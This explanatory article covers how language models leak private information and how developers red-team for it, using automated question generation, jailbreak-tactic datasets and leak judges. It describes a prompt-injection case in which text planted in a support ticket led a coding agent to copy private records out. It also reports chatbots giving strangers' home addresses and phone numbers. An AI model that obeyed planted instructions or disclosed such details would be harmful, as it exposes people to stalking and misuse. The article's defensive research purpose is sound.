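# Defending language models against prompts that seek private information, and how red-team datasets are used to do it

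## How a prompt can draw private information out of a language model

A prompt to a language model violates privacy if answering it would disclose personal information to someone who should not have it. Personal information, which engineers often call PII, is information about an identifiable person, such as a phone number, a home address or a diagnosis. Developers can train the model to refuse such prompts, filter its inputs and outputs, remove the personal information beforehand, or write better instructions for models that handle other people's data. They also attack their own systems to find prompts that still work, and use the results to improve the defences.

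A language model is a program that continues a text. In pre-training, the first long round of training, software adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Much of this collection, called the training data, comes from the web. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the next stage post-training, a group of techniques for refining the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic) and Grok (xAI) are chatbots that run on such models.

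The company that runs a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The system prompt, the conversation so far and any records or documents that the software supplies make up the model's context. An agent is a language model with tools for tasks such as opening a mailbox, querying a database, searching the web or sending a message. It takes many steps towards a goal, often with little supervision.

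### Four places the information can come from

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy incidents by the model's role: data store, autonomous agent, search engine or inference engine. The information comes from a different source in each role, and a defence that works for one can be useless for another. Their scheme also includes leaks from the company that stores the conversations, in which the model plays no direct part and which training it to refuse cannot prevent. In January 2025, for example, the security firm Wiz found a publicly accessible database of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that contained chat histories.

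Researchers have studied memorised training data more than any other source of leaked private information. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular passages or facts from its training data. Suppose a choir's website once listed its treasurer's mobile number, and forty other sites copied the page. Years later a user asks a chatbot for the number, and the model gives the right one without looking it up. A developer can guard against this by deleting the number from the data before training. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, also lists differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the trained model, and unlearning, which tries to make a finished model lose specified material. When a user asks for the number, the model can still refuse or a filter can block it.

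Researchers disagree about how much memorisation endangers people. Mireshghallah and Li consider the risk of verbatim memorisation from pre-training overrated, because a passage usually has to be repeated many times before a model reproduces it exactly. They see little risk in passages that occurred fewer than four times, which is why the choir's page needed its forty copies. They worry more about fine-tuning, because the datasets are smaller, the model goes over them more often, and they often include what users typed. Still, repetition on the web is not rare. They cite a count of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in one public web archive that developers use for training, and 63% of these passwords and keys appeared on more than one page.

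The second source of private information is the context. Suppose a hotel gives its booking assistant the guest list, and a caller asks which room Mr Okafor is in. Cleaning the training data would not help, because the list is in the model's context. The hotel can withhold the list until the caller has proved who they are, instruct the assistant about what it may tell to whom, or have a second program check each reply before it goes out. *PrivAct* (2026), a paper on training models to respect privacy, attributes such leaks to both deliberate attacks and ordinary, benign exchanges. Mireshghallah and Li report that on ConfAIde, a 2023 test of whether models withhold information when they should, GPT-4 disclosed private information inappropriately 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are more a starting point than a description of current systems.

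An outsider can also reach an agent's context without talking to the agent. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which a malicious user planted text in a support ticket. A coding agent with full access to the company's database read the ticket, treated the text as instructions, and copied private records into the ticket, where the attacker could see them. The attack required access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these stops that attack, but usually limits what the agent can do.

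A chatbot with web search can reveal private information from pages its developer doesn't control. Suppose a beekeeping club posts minutes that include the home address of the member who stores the spare hives, and a chatbot finds the file and repeats the address. The developer can't delete the minutes, but it can train the model to decline the request, or filter the search results and the reply. Being hard to find gives such information little protection. Mireshghallah and Li show a ChatGPT research tool recovering the name of someone's cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions, from a comment in a web page's code.

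A model can infer a private fact that no page or record states. For example, if an anonymous contributor to a baking forum mentions a late ferry, a local word for a bread roll and a mill that closed last spring, the model could name the town. Because the fact isn't stored, developers can't delete it in advance, and a filter that looks for known strings has nothing to match. The remaining defenses are to train the model not to identify anonymous people, or to help writers make the clues less specific before posting.

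Prompts can draw out private information most effectively when the model combines web search with inference. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested this on 15 model configurations, using 822 synthetic interview transcripts that each drew on public facts about a real person whose identity the researchers knew. In six configurations that could search the web, 18% to 45% of the names the models proposed were right. Among names the models marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were right, so an attacker can tell which guesses to trust. In 37% of the replies that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it while searching, and 58% of the replies that withheld it still described details that set the person apart. Checking only the final answer for a name would catch none of these replies.

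Research has covered these origins unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either memorised training data or the protection of chats that a provider holds. Only 2% dealt with leaks through agents. There is therefore less evidence on defences for agents, search and inference.

### Why "private" is not a list of data types

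All four examples assumed that someone should not have the information. A list of sensitive items is not enough to decide when that is true, and much of the research relies on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to do so. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. Five things describe a flow: the data subject (the person the information is about), the sender who holds it, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it is passed on).

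| | To the doctor | To the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | the patient | the patient |
| Sender | the clinic | the clinic |
| Recipient | the treating neurologist | the personnel office |
| Type of information | a diagnosis of epilepsy | a diagnosis of epilepsy |
| Transmission principle | in confidence, for treatment | without the patient's agreement |

A patient expects their doctor to be told about their epilepsy, but telling their employer is a serious breach, even if the wording is identical. It is appropriate again if the patient tells the employer in person to get out of night shifts. A filter that blocks the word "epilepsy" would stop all three disclosures. Declining a request that should have been answered is called over-refusal, and a clinic will soon switch off a filter that keeps its assistant from writing to a neurologist.

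The same reasoning applies to facts that are already public. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, compares a property record in a government filing cabinet with the same record on the site of a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's details. To read the paper record, a stranger has to know roughly where the person lives and go there. The broker's customer needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age. The type of information is the same, but the recipients and the terms of access are very different. Norms also change over time. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes how American cities used to deliver to every home a book listing nearly everyone's phone number and address, and nobody thought it odd.

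For a chatbot the recipient is the hard part. It seldom knows who is typing, and people can claim to be anyone.

### Addresses and phone numbers in strangers' hands

In December 2025 the technology site Futurism tested how readily Grok would locate ordinary people. Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* describes entering the names of 33 non-public people into the free web version, with little else in the prompt. Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them, a previous address for seven more, and a correct workplace for four. In about a dozen cases it gave details of other people instead, often as a list of people with similar names and their supposed addresses. It refused outright once. It also gave much information that the reporters had not asked for, including phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives.

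ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests, which suggests that the difference lay in what xAI had chosen to prevent. Grok's model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safeguards, mentioned filters against harmful requests but did not list requests for personal information among them. xAI's terms of service forbade users to violate a person's privacy, but such a rule does not stop a model from answering. Sherman notes that Futurism's screenshots showed a data broker credited as the source of at least some of the addresses, so Grok more likely found those by searching than by recalling memorised data. Thirty-three names are too few to give a reliable rate, but enough to show that the safeguard was missing.

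Sherman's own tests, in January 2026, began with a request for someone's home address that didn't name the person. Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else one might find such an address, and both answered at some length. Gemini immediately named specific people-search companies. ChatGPT at first listed only types of sources, with warnings about stalking and the law, but named ten companies when Sherman asked for them.

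It is debatable whether the second answer is a failure. Sherman concedes that an ordinary search engine would turn up the same companies, and blames the brokers first. People also look for addresses for legitimate reasons, such as delivering court papers. But a test that only checks whether the reply contains an address would score both chatbots as safe, even though a stalker would learn where to look for one. The opening request also named no one, so the refusals are weak evidence of how the same chatbots would respond to a real name and a more persistent user.

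Phone number leaks drew wider attention in May 2026, when Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that chatbots were giving out people's real numbers. Her article covered research by the doctoral student Yael Eiger and two collaborators into how chatbots can help find information about individuals (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, 2026). Novak relates that one person in the article, a software developer in Israel, began to get customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number.

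Novak, a journalist, then asked several chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave one that had been his for many years, apparently taken from a public-records request he filed in 2016, which was now online as a PDF. It also gave an old home address from the same document, and later the number of a different Matt Novak in Los Angeles. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to give him the number, and Grok refused even when he pleaded that it was a matter of life and death. These results nearly reverse what Futurism found five months earlier. Novak's test is too narrow to show that xAI had fixed Grok or that OpenAI had broken ChatGPT, because he asked about only one person, a journalist with a large public record, and asked for a phone number first. It does show that a chatbot's response to one request for private information is not a reliable guide to its response to another.

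These reports describe two kinds of failure. In a disclosure, the chatbot gives a true detail about the person the user asked about, as ChatGPT did with Novak's old number. In an error, it gives a real number that belongs to somebody else. *El extraño caso del hombre...* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes the clearest recent error, which affected Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer. In August 2026 an angry customer wrote to him about a late pharmacy order and sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave his number as the pharmacy's. Other people then contacted him looking for a bicycle shop, a car wash or a delivery of mangoes. Between August and October he received at least eight such calls and messages. Most of those he could trace came from Gemini Flash, and one came from ChatGPT.

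Nobody has established why Gemini and ChatGPT gave out Fernando's phone number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) summarises the rival explanations. Fernando has had the line since 2021, and the safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks the number may once have appeared on commercial pages that ended up in the training data. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo suggests that the models may have made it up, since they do not produce digits quite at random and some combinations recur. Google also mentioned a possible hallucination, meaning false output that a model presents as fact. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing. Outsiders can hardly settle the question because, as *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out, most leading developers do not disclose where their training data comes from.

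Which defence would have helped depends on which explanation is right. Removing the old listings might have prevented the calls if Petrini is right, but if Hernández-Orallo is right, there was nothing to remove. Refusal training would not help in either case, because asking for a pharmacy's number is a legitimate request. The chatbot would have to check the number against the pharmacy's own page or leave it out. The mistake still harmed privacy, and not only Fernando's. One woman, believing she was writing to a clinic, sent him an enquiry about a gynaecological treatment with her name and photograph attached.

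### Finding failures and repairing them

Journalists found these failures by typing in requests and reading the answers. Developers do much the same on a larger scale, both before and after release. Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, in order to fix the failures. The model being tested is called the target model. The process is a cycle, which the hotel's booking assistant can illustrate.

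The hotel's engineers first fill the guest list with invented people, so that no real guest is at risk and everyone knows exactly which facts are secret. Then the engineers or a second model write many prompts meant to reveal who is staying where. A human or machine judge compares each reply with the list and decides whether the assistant disclosed anything. The engineers save each prompt and reply in a red-team dataset, along with the judge's verdict.

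The repair depends on what went wrong. The engineers can rewrite the assistant's instructions or fine-tune it on examples in which it declines, which is called refusal training. They can add a guard model, a separate model that screens requests, replies or actions and can block them. Or they can stop giving the assistant the whole list. They then test again with new prompts, because the assistant may have learned to recognise only the old ones. Some of the new prompts should take the repair into account. The engineers also need to test ordinary questions from guests, because an assistant that will no longer tell Mr Okafor his own room number needs more work.

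## How automated red teaming builds a collection of privacy prompts

The hotel's engineers could write a few dozen test prompts in an afternoon, but those would cover only the approaches they had thought of. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model from 2021. The chatbot had no refusal training, only a handwritten prompt describing how it should behave, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the method remains much more relevant.

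### A model that writes the questions

A "red" model writes a question, x, and the target model answers with a reply, y. A detector then gives the pair a score, r(x, y), which is high if the reply looks harmful, and the software keeps the questions that scored high. The detector can be a trained classifier that estimates how likely a reply is to be offensive, or a few lines of code that look for the pattern of a phone number. The method needs only the target's replies, not its parameters, so it also works on a model that the tester can reach only through a chat window.

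Perez and colleagues tried four ways of generating questions with the red model, looking for questions that drew offensive replies. In zero-shot generation, they gave the red model the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue, so nobody had to write an example. They collected half a million different questions this way, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

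Stochastic few-shot generation adds five of these questions to the list before the red model continues it. The software picks the five at random, giving a higher chance to those that drew bad replies. A question's chance of being picked is proportional to e^(r/T), where r is its score and T is the temperature setting. Perez and colleagues used T = 0.1, which makes a question with a score of 1 about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.

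Supervised learning changes the red model itself, by fine-tuning it on the zero-shot questions that worked. Reinforcement learning starts from that fine-tuned model and trains it further to maximise

E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from pᵣ(x) and y drawn from pₜ(y | x).

Here pᵣ is the red model and pₜ is the target. The aim is to make the target's replies as harmful as possible on average across the questions the red model might write. In practice, the reward for a question was −log(1 − r), which climbs steeply as r, the detector's probability that the reply is offensive, approaches 1.

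That objective has a cheap solution, which is to find one question that works and keep asking it. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

loss = (1 − α) × L + α × KL(pᵣ ‖ p₀)

L is the reinforcement-learning loss, which training minimizes to raise the reward, and p₀ is the red model before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the red model's next-word probabilities have moved from those of p₀. A larger α keeps the questions closer to the varied ones the model started with but puts less weight on raising the reward.

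| How the questions were written | Offensive replies | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 69.1% |

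Methods that drew offensive replies more often also produced less varied questions. At the lowest α, the target replied offensively over 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The red model had learned to ask mostly what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because that question tended to draw offensive replies.

This repetition is a serious defect in a dataset. Ten thousand versions of one question will teach a model to refuse that question and perhaps nothing more. The trade-off isn't fixed, though. When Perez and colleagues used a red model one-fortieth the size, with few-shot generation and a very low temperature, its questions drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time and were more varied than the human ones. About 36% of those questions were themselves offensive, a similar share to the human ones, so neither set represents polite attackers well.

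### What the 2022 privacy tests found

To find memorised text, Perez and colleagues searched the chatbot's existing replies to the half-million zero-shot questions for any 13 consecutive words that also occurred in the training data. They found 1,709 such replies, or about one in 300. Not all of the copied text was private. In 106 cases the chatbot was supplying a quotation that the question had asked for, and in another it named its favourite books by copying a list from somebody's blog. The test detects copying, which is only loosely related to harm. It can flag a famous poem, but it misses a mobile number on its own because the number is too short.

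In 821 of the 1,709 cases, the 13 words occurred exactly once in the training data. This seems to conflict with Mireshghallah and Li's view that passages seen fewer than four times carry little risk. The test may explain part of the difference, because it can count a sentence as occurring once even if many pages reprint it with a word changed. A rate of 821 replies in half a million is low, but it is still worrying for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day.

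The researchers changed the heading of the list so that the red model would write questions about a person's phone number, then did the same for email addresses, home addresses and US Social Security numbers. They generated 100,000 questions of each kind, used search patterns to find matching strings in the replies, and checked the matches against the training data.

| Questions about | Replies with a match | Distinct items | Found in the training data | Found there exactly once |
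|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 | 72 |
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 | 130 |
| Social Security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 | not reported |
| Home addresses | 1 | 1 | apparently invented | not applicable |

About 200 of the 479 phone numbers were helplines for suicide prevention, poison control, government agencies and customer service. The chatbot sometimes gave these in the right context, especially if the number occurred more than 1,000 times in the training data. Numbers that occurred fewer than 100 times almost always appeared in the wrong context, for example as the chatbot's own number. Four years later, the same kind of error led pharmacy customers to call Fernando.

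Some of the numbers found only once were real mobile numbers. A few of these matches could be coincidence, because a model that makes up plausible numbers will sometimes produce a real one. A made-up full email address is less likely to match a real one by chance, and some of the emails belonged to real people. Of the 32 Social Security numbers, 31 looked obviously fake, such as 123-45-6789, and one may have been real.

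Perez and colleagues concluded from the single address that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out valid home addresses. The evidence is thin. Their pattern required a number followed by the name of one of about 20,000 cities, so it would have missed a street address without a city. The questions were also a weak test. In the random sample the researchers printed, most ask about the listener, hardly any name a third person, and a few are about jokes or soft drinks. Futurism got a very different result when it gave real names to Grok, a chatbot with web search.

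All these privacy questions came from zero-shot generation, the least effective of the four methods at drawing offensive replies. Perez and colleagues suggested training the red model to extract memorised data but did not do it here, so a determined attacker might have obtained more. PrivAgent, a later system, trains its attacking model for privacy attacks.

Perez and colleagues proposed several fixes for these failures but did not test them. For phone numbers, they recommended monitoring all the numbers a chatbot generates and blocking any that are rare in the training data. This would have stopped most of the wrong numbers, but it would also block the correct number of a small shop that only a few pages mention. For copied text, a chatbot could give a standard answer when a user asks for a quotation, or generate a new reply if the first one contains quotation marks. Developers could also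 delete the source of a bad reply from the next model's training data, or fine-tune the current model to make that reply less likely.

A developer has some advantages over an attacker. Before release, it can send the model as many questions as its computers allow. It can also look up a leaked string in the training data, while an outsider often can't tell a real number from an invented one. But the attacker needs only one success, and a test that finds no failures is evidence only about the kinds of questions it included.

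### What people find

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic used people for the same job. They hired 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from models of up to 52 billion parameters. Each attempt was a conversation, usually one to four turns long. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave Anthropic pairs of better and worse replies to train on. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

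The instructions did not specify a topic. When the researchers later mapped the conversations by similarity of meaning, they found a cluster of 916 attempts to obtain personal information, about 2.4% of the total. Even a large general collection can therefore contain few privacy prompts if nobody asks for them.

People repeat themselves too. Around 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some filled in the same template repeatedly, which made sense because they were paid by the task. Still, human and machine attackers seem to find different attacks. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies in their tests, and 37 of them never appeared in the human-written dataset they used for comparison.

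The data included attempts to obtain personal information, so before Anthropic published it, Ganguli and colleagues used a search pattern to remove anything that might be personal information. They checked by hand and found that the model had made up some of the addresses. They could not easily verify the Social Security and driving licence numbers, so they removed possible cases to be safe. As a result, the public version is missing material that privacy researchers would want to study.

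### Newer ways to get variety

Researchers later looked for ways to get the variety of human attacks without paying for each one. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers had GPT-4 pick out the jailbreak tactics in two public collections of real users' chatbot conversations. A jailbreak is a rewording meant to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. GPT-4 found about 105,000 uses of these tactics, which the researchers grouped into about 5,700 distinct types. A language model then rewrites a plain harmful request using a random selection of tactics, and two filters discard results that are off the subject or no longer harmful.

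The researchers compared WildTeaming with PAIR, an older method in which a model revises an attack by trial and error. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, the two were almost equal at finding a single attack that worked, at 79.9% and 78.6%. The researchers also measured how often each method found a target number of clearly different attacks within 30 tries, averaged over targets of one to five. WildTeaming reached 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) criticizes WildTeaming for combining tactics at random and learning nothing from its successes. Perez and colleagues' reinforcement learning had the opposite fault, because it learned from its successes but varied its attacks too little.

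*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewriting existing requests keeps the results too close to the originals. It starts instead from personas, short descriptions of imaginary people such as an engineer or a pharmacist. An attacking model with weak safety training writes questions that such a person might ask and that could lead to a harmful answer. Ten questions for each of 200,000 personas produced 2 million candidates.

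Sending all of these to several target models would have cost too much, so Diao and colleagues tried 50,000 of them on six small models and counted, for each one, how many models gave a reply that an automated judge marked as unsafe. They then trained another model, the verifier, to predict this count from the question alone. Among the remaining questions, the 820 with a predicted count of six became the Hard set and the 6,342 with a predicted count of five became the Medium set, which together make up less than 0.4% of the candidates.

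The attacking model can rewrite its low-scoring questions. In one trial, a round of rewriting 50,000 questions with a score of 0 produced 135 Hard and 483 Medium ones. When Diao and colleagues tried the rewritten questions on GPT-4o, the share of unsafe replies rose from 6% to 62%.

The finished Hard set drew unsafe replies from two models that are now old, GPT-4o (82% of the time) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (44%). Human-written questions from an older dataset, BeaverTails, did so 3% and 1% of the time. Diao and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model to refuse 2,000 of the Medium questions, which helped most with questions in the style it had trained on. Its rate of unsafe replies fell from 70% to 0.4% on the Hard set, but only from 45% to 19% on attacks from a different system, ReNeLLM, and it rose slightly, from 2.6% to 3.7%, on attacks from a third, CodeChameleon.

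Some of these questions may do little harm. In one printed example, a dog owner asks for home remedies to use instead of antibiotics. In another, an engineer asks about overlooked security flaws in satellite communications, and GPT-4o gives standard advice about encryption and authentication. Three human experts largely agreed with the automated judge on a sample of questions and replies, but they used the judge's own guidelines, which may be too broad. A high success rate could therefore result from a strict judge as well as from clever attacks.

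The AutoRed method also doesn't transfer directly to privacy. Diao and colleagues sort the Hard set by the persona's industry, skill and attitude, with healthcare the largest industry at 21%, but these categories don't show how many questions seek personal information. More importantly, each question stands alone, so the model is given no private information, such as a guest list, that it could leak.

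### What public safety datasets contain on privacy

Developers can take ready-made privacy prompts from general safety datasets. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built one of the largest, *BeaverTails*, and WildTeaming produced WildJailbreak. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) and *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024), which both use such datasets, describe the three smaller or less documented ones in the table.

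| Dataset | Contents | Privacy part |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, from 16,851 prompts | one of 14 overlapping categories |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | pairs of replies for preference training | one of 19 categories |
| HEx-PHI | 330 harmful prompts | one of 11 categories, which average 30 prompts each |
| CatQA | 550 harmful questions | 50 questions |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 prompt-reply pairs | harmless questions about public and fictional people's details, among other types |

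Where there is a definite figure, it is small, such as the ten prompts per category that Ji and colleagues used in their own comparison of chatbots. Figures from later papers can also mislead. *SGM* (2025) reports 198 items on privacy and consent in a sample of 1,966 from BeaverTails-V, a related dataset with images. The researchers deliberately took similar numbers from nearly every category, so the 10% share doesn't show how common such items are in the full dataset.

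Privacy prompts are also hard to count in BeaverTails because its labels apply to a question and answer together. As *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, a harmful question followed by a refusal can count as safe. The pairs labelled as privacy violations are therefore only those with bad answers, and the number of questions that sought private information could be much higher. Anyone who selects training prompts by this label will miss the privacy prompts that the original model refused.

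The category also mixes requests for personal information with requests for help invading someone's privacy. Ji and colleagues define it as invading someone's privacy, including unauthorised access to personal data, stalking and doxing (publishing someone's details to expose them). A request for advice on following an ex-partner fits this definition, although the answer might contain no personal information. Refusing to explain how to stalk someone and refusing to give out an address are both useful, but a model can learn one without the other.

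The labellers' instructions were blunter than the definition. They prohibited giving out home addresses, contact details and incomes, but allowed reasonable public information about public figures, such as how many children Bill Gates has. They also required the model to refuse requests about a user's relatives, because it has no information about who those relatives are. This rule is sensible for an anonymous chatbot, but wrong for a hospital's assistant that has checked the identity of a patient's daughter and has the patient's consent to talk to her.

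The BeaverTails questions mainly lack context. They don't specify who is asking or on what terms, so contextual integrity can't be used to judge them. They also include no secret for a model to protect. Ji and colleagues generated the answers with Alpaca-7B, a small model that was given only the question, so any address in its answers was either memorized in training or made up. They took many of the questions from Anthropic's conversations but kept only the first question of each, which excludes attacks that begin innocently and ask for private information later. Methods that search over whole conversations have to generate those attacks themselves.

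### What one record needs

A useful privacy record must include what these datasets leave out. Suppose a public swimming pool has an assistant that can read its list of people taking lessons. The pool's engineers invent a swimmer, Ilse Varga, and add her to a test copy of the list with a mobile number and a note that she has severe asthma. One record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
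| Prompt | A caller asks why Ilse Varga missed Tuesday's lesson and how to reach her. |
| Source of the information | The assistant's context: the lesson list, with her number and the note about asthma. |
| Who asks | A man who says he is a friend. The assistant has no way to check. |
| What may be shared | With him, nothing. With the instructor on duty, the asthma, for safety during the lesson. |
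| Reply | The assistant withholds the number but mentions that her asthma has been bad. |
| Verdict | Leak. It disclosed the diagnosis and withheld the phone number. |
| Harmless twin | The instructor, logged in with a staff account, asks which of Tuesday's swimmers may need an inhaler. The assistant should name Ilse. |

The fix depends on the source of the disclosed information. In this case, the engineers can hide the health notes from callers. The entries for who is asking and what may be shared replace a vague sense that the reply was wrong with a rule that others can apply. The engineers can also reuse the record by changing the caller to the instructor, which makes the same disclosure correct.

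The verdict lists each item separately. The assistant refused part of the request, so a judge that looked only for a refusal or a phone number would have passed it. The date and the exact version of the assistant are also worth recording. Diao and colleagues note that published test prompts can end up in the training data of later models, and a good score may then mean only that the model was trained on the test prompts.

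Without the harmless twin, an assistant that refused every question would get full marks. Some general datasets already include harmless counterparts. Two of WildJailbreak's four components are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* used GPT-4 to write a harmless question on the same topic for each harmful one in CatQA. For privacy, matching the topic isn't enough, because answering a general question about asthma would disclose nothing about Ilse. The twin should require disclosing the same fact to someone entitled to it, so that the assistant can pass only by telling the two recipients apart.

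Like the hotel's guests, Ilse is invented, so using her puts nobody at risk and makes it clear which details are secret. The pool can also publish its records in full, whereas Anthropic had to remove possible personal information from its dataset. If the assistant mentions Ilse's asthma, that detail is very unlikely to have come from elsewhere.

The engineers still have to choose the details carefully. A phone number made up at random may belong to somebody, as Fernando's experience suggests, so it is safer to use one reserved for fiction, such as those the British regulator Ofcom sets aside for television drama.

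Invented people are also of limited use for the other sources of private information. The engineers can't use Ilse to test memorisation unless they add her details to the training data before training the model, and a web search won't find her. *AgentDoxx* could measure how well models identify people from scattered public facts only because its synthetic transcripts were based on real people.

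## How a reply is judged to be a leak

The record about Ilse Varga included the verdict that the assistant had disclosed her asthma and withheld her phone number. A person could reach that verdict in seconds, but automated red teaming can produce hundreds of thousands of replies, so a program usually has to judge them, such as a search pattern or another language model.

Most figures for attacks and defences are counts of a judge's verdicts. The most common is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge marks as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how far it can stray from the truth. If α is the true rate, then on average

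measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real leaks that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In one example, systems A and B both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. It catches 76% of A's failures and wrongly flags 16% of A's harmless replies, while the figures for B are 90% and 30%. The measured failure rate is therefore 46% for A and 60% for B, so B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

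False alarms matter most when real leaks are rare. Suppose a chatbot leaks in 1% of its replies, and the judge catches 90% of leaks but wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. The measured rate will be about 5.9%, and most of the flagged replies will be harmless. If the developer then fixed every leak, the measured rate would fall only to 5%, so the fix would seem to have had little effect.

Testers who know the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) can calculate the true leak rate, α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). To find the TPR and FPR, people have to label a sample of replies from each system and each type of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies of jailbreaks rarely do this.

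### Text that looks like personal information

The easiest way to check a reply is with a search pattern, such as one that finds any ten digits grouped like an American phone number. This takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same reply. But it misses numbers spelled out in words, numbers in another country's format, and anything with no fixed format, such as a diagnosis. It also flags made-up numbers and the numbers of helplines and shops. Most of the phone numbers that Perez and colleagues found with such patterns were not in the training data.

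Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured this gap in an ablation study, which changes one factor at a time to see its effect. They used seven small, older models whose training data is public and includes emails from Enron, a bankrupt American energy company. From these emails they compiled a list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers. For each run of 5,000 prompts, they counted the distinct strings in the right format (the extracted count) and how many of those were on the list (the verified count).

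In one test, every prompt was an email header with nothing filled in after "From", "To" or "Subject". The largest model, GPT-J-6B, produced 4,963 distinct strings that looked like email addresses, and 374 of them were on the list. These figures, like those in the table, are averages over three runs.

| Model and prompts | Looked like personal information | Verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
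| GPT-J-6B, blank headers | 4,963 email addresses | 374 | 7.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B, blank headers | 6,382 email addresses | 263 | 4.1% |
| Pythia-70M, blank headers | 379 email addresses | 1 | 0.3% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, sentences leading up to contact details | 1,632 email addresses | 27 | 1.7% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, same sentences | 939 phone numbers | 15 | 1.6% |

Checking only the format would have overstated the leak more than tenfold in every row. It would also have ranked the models in the wrong order, since Pythia-1.4B wrote more address-like strings than GPT-J-6B but fewer real addresses.

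The choice of prompt also affected how much the model leaked. Sentences leading up to contact details drew only 114 verified email addresses from GPT-J-6B, far fewer than the blank headers did. The opening words of real Enron emails drew 413, so knowing some of the training data helped an attacker little more than knowing only what an email looks like. The advantage was larger for phone numbers, with 180 extracted with that knowledge and 76 without it.

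Verified counts also allow a better test of how much repetition matters. Makhlouf and colleagues pooled all 63 of their runs and counted the listed addresses that the models produced at least once. The models produced three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred only once in the training data, 76 of the 23,173 that occurred two or three times, and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred 50 times or more. This broadly supports Mireshghallah and Li's view that rarely repeated text carries little risk, but the leak rate did not change sharply at four occurrences. It stayed below 1% up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. Phone numbers leaked more readily, and the models produced eight of the 564 that occurred once.

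A model may give a person's real email address without having memorised it, because many companies form addresses from first and last names and the model could guess correctly. Makhlouf and colleagues still count a correct guess as a leak, because it exposes a real person's contact details.

The verified count also misses real leaks. The list covers only Enron, so a real address from elsewhere in the training data counts as invented. Fernando's number would also be judged harmless if the chatbots had generated it by chance. Checking against training data can't detect information that a model found by searching, read in its context or inferred. Outsiders can seldom run this check.

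### Looking for planted secrets

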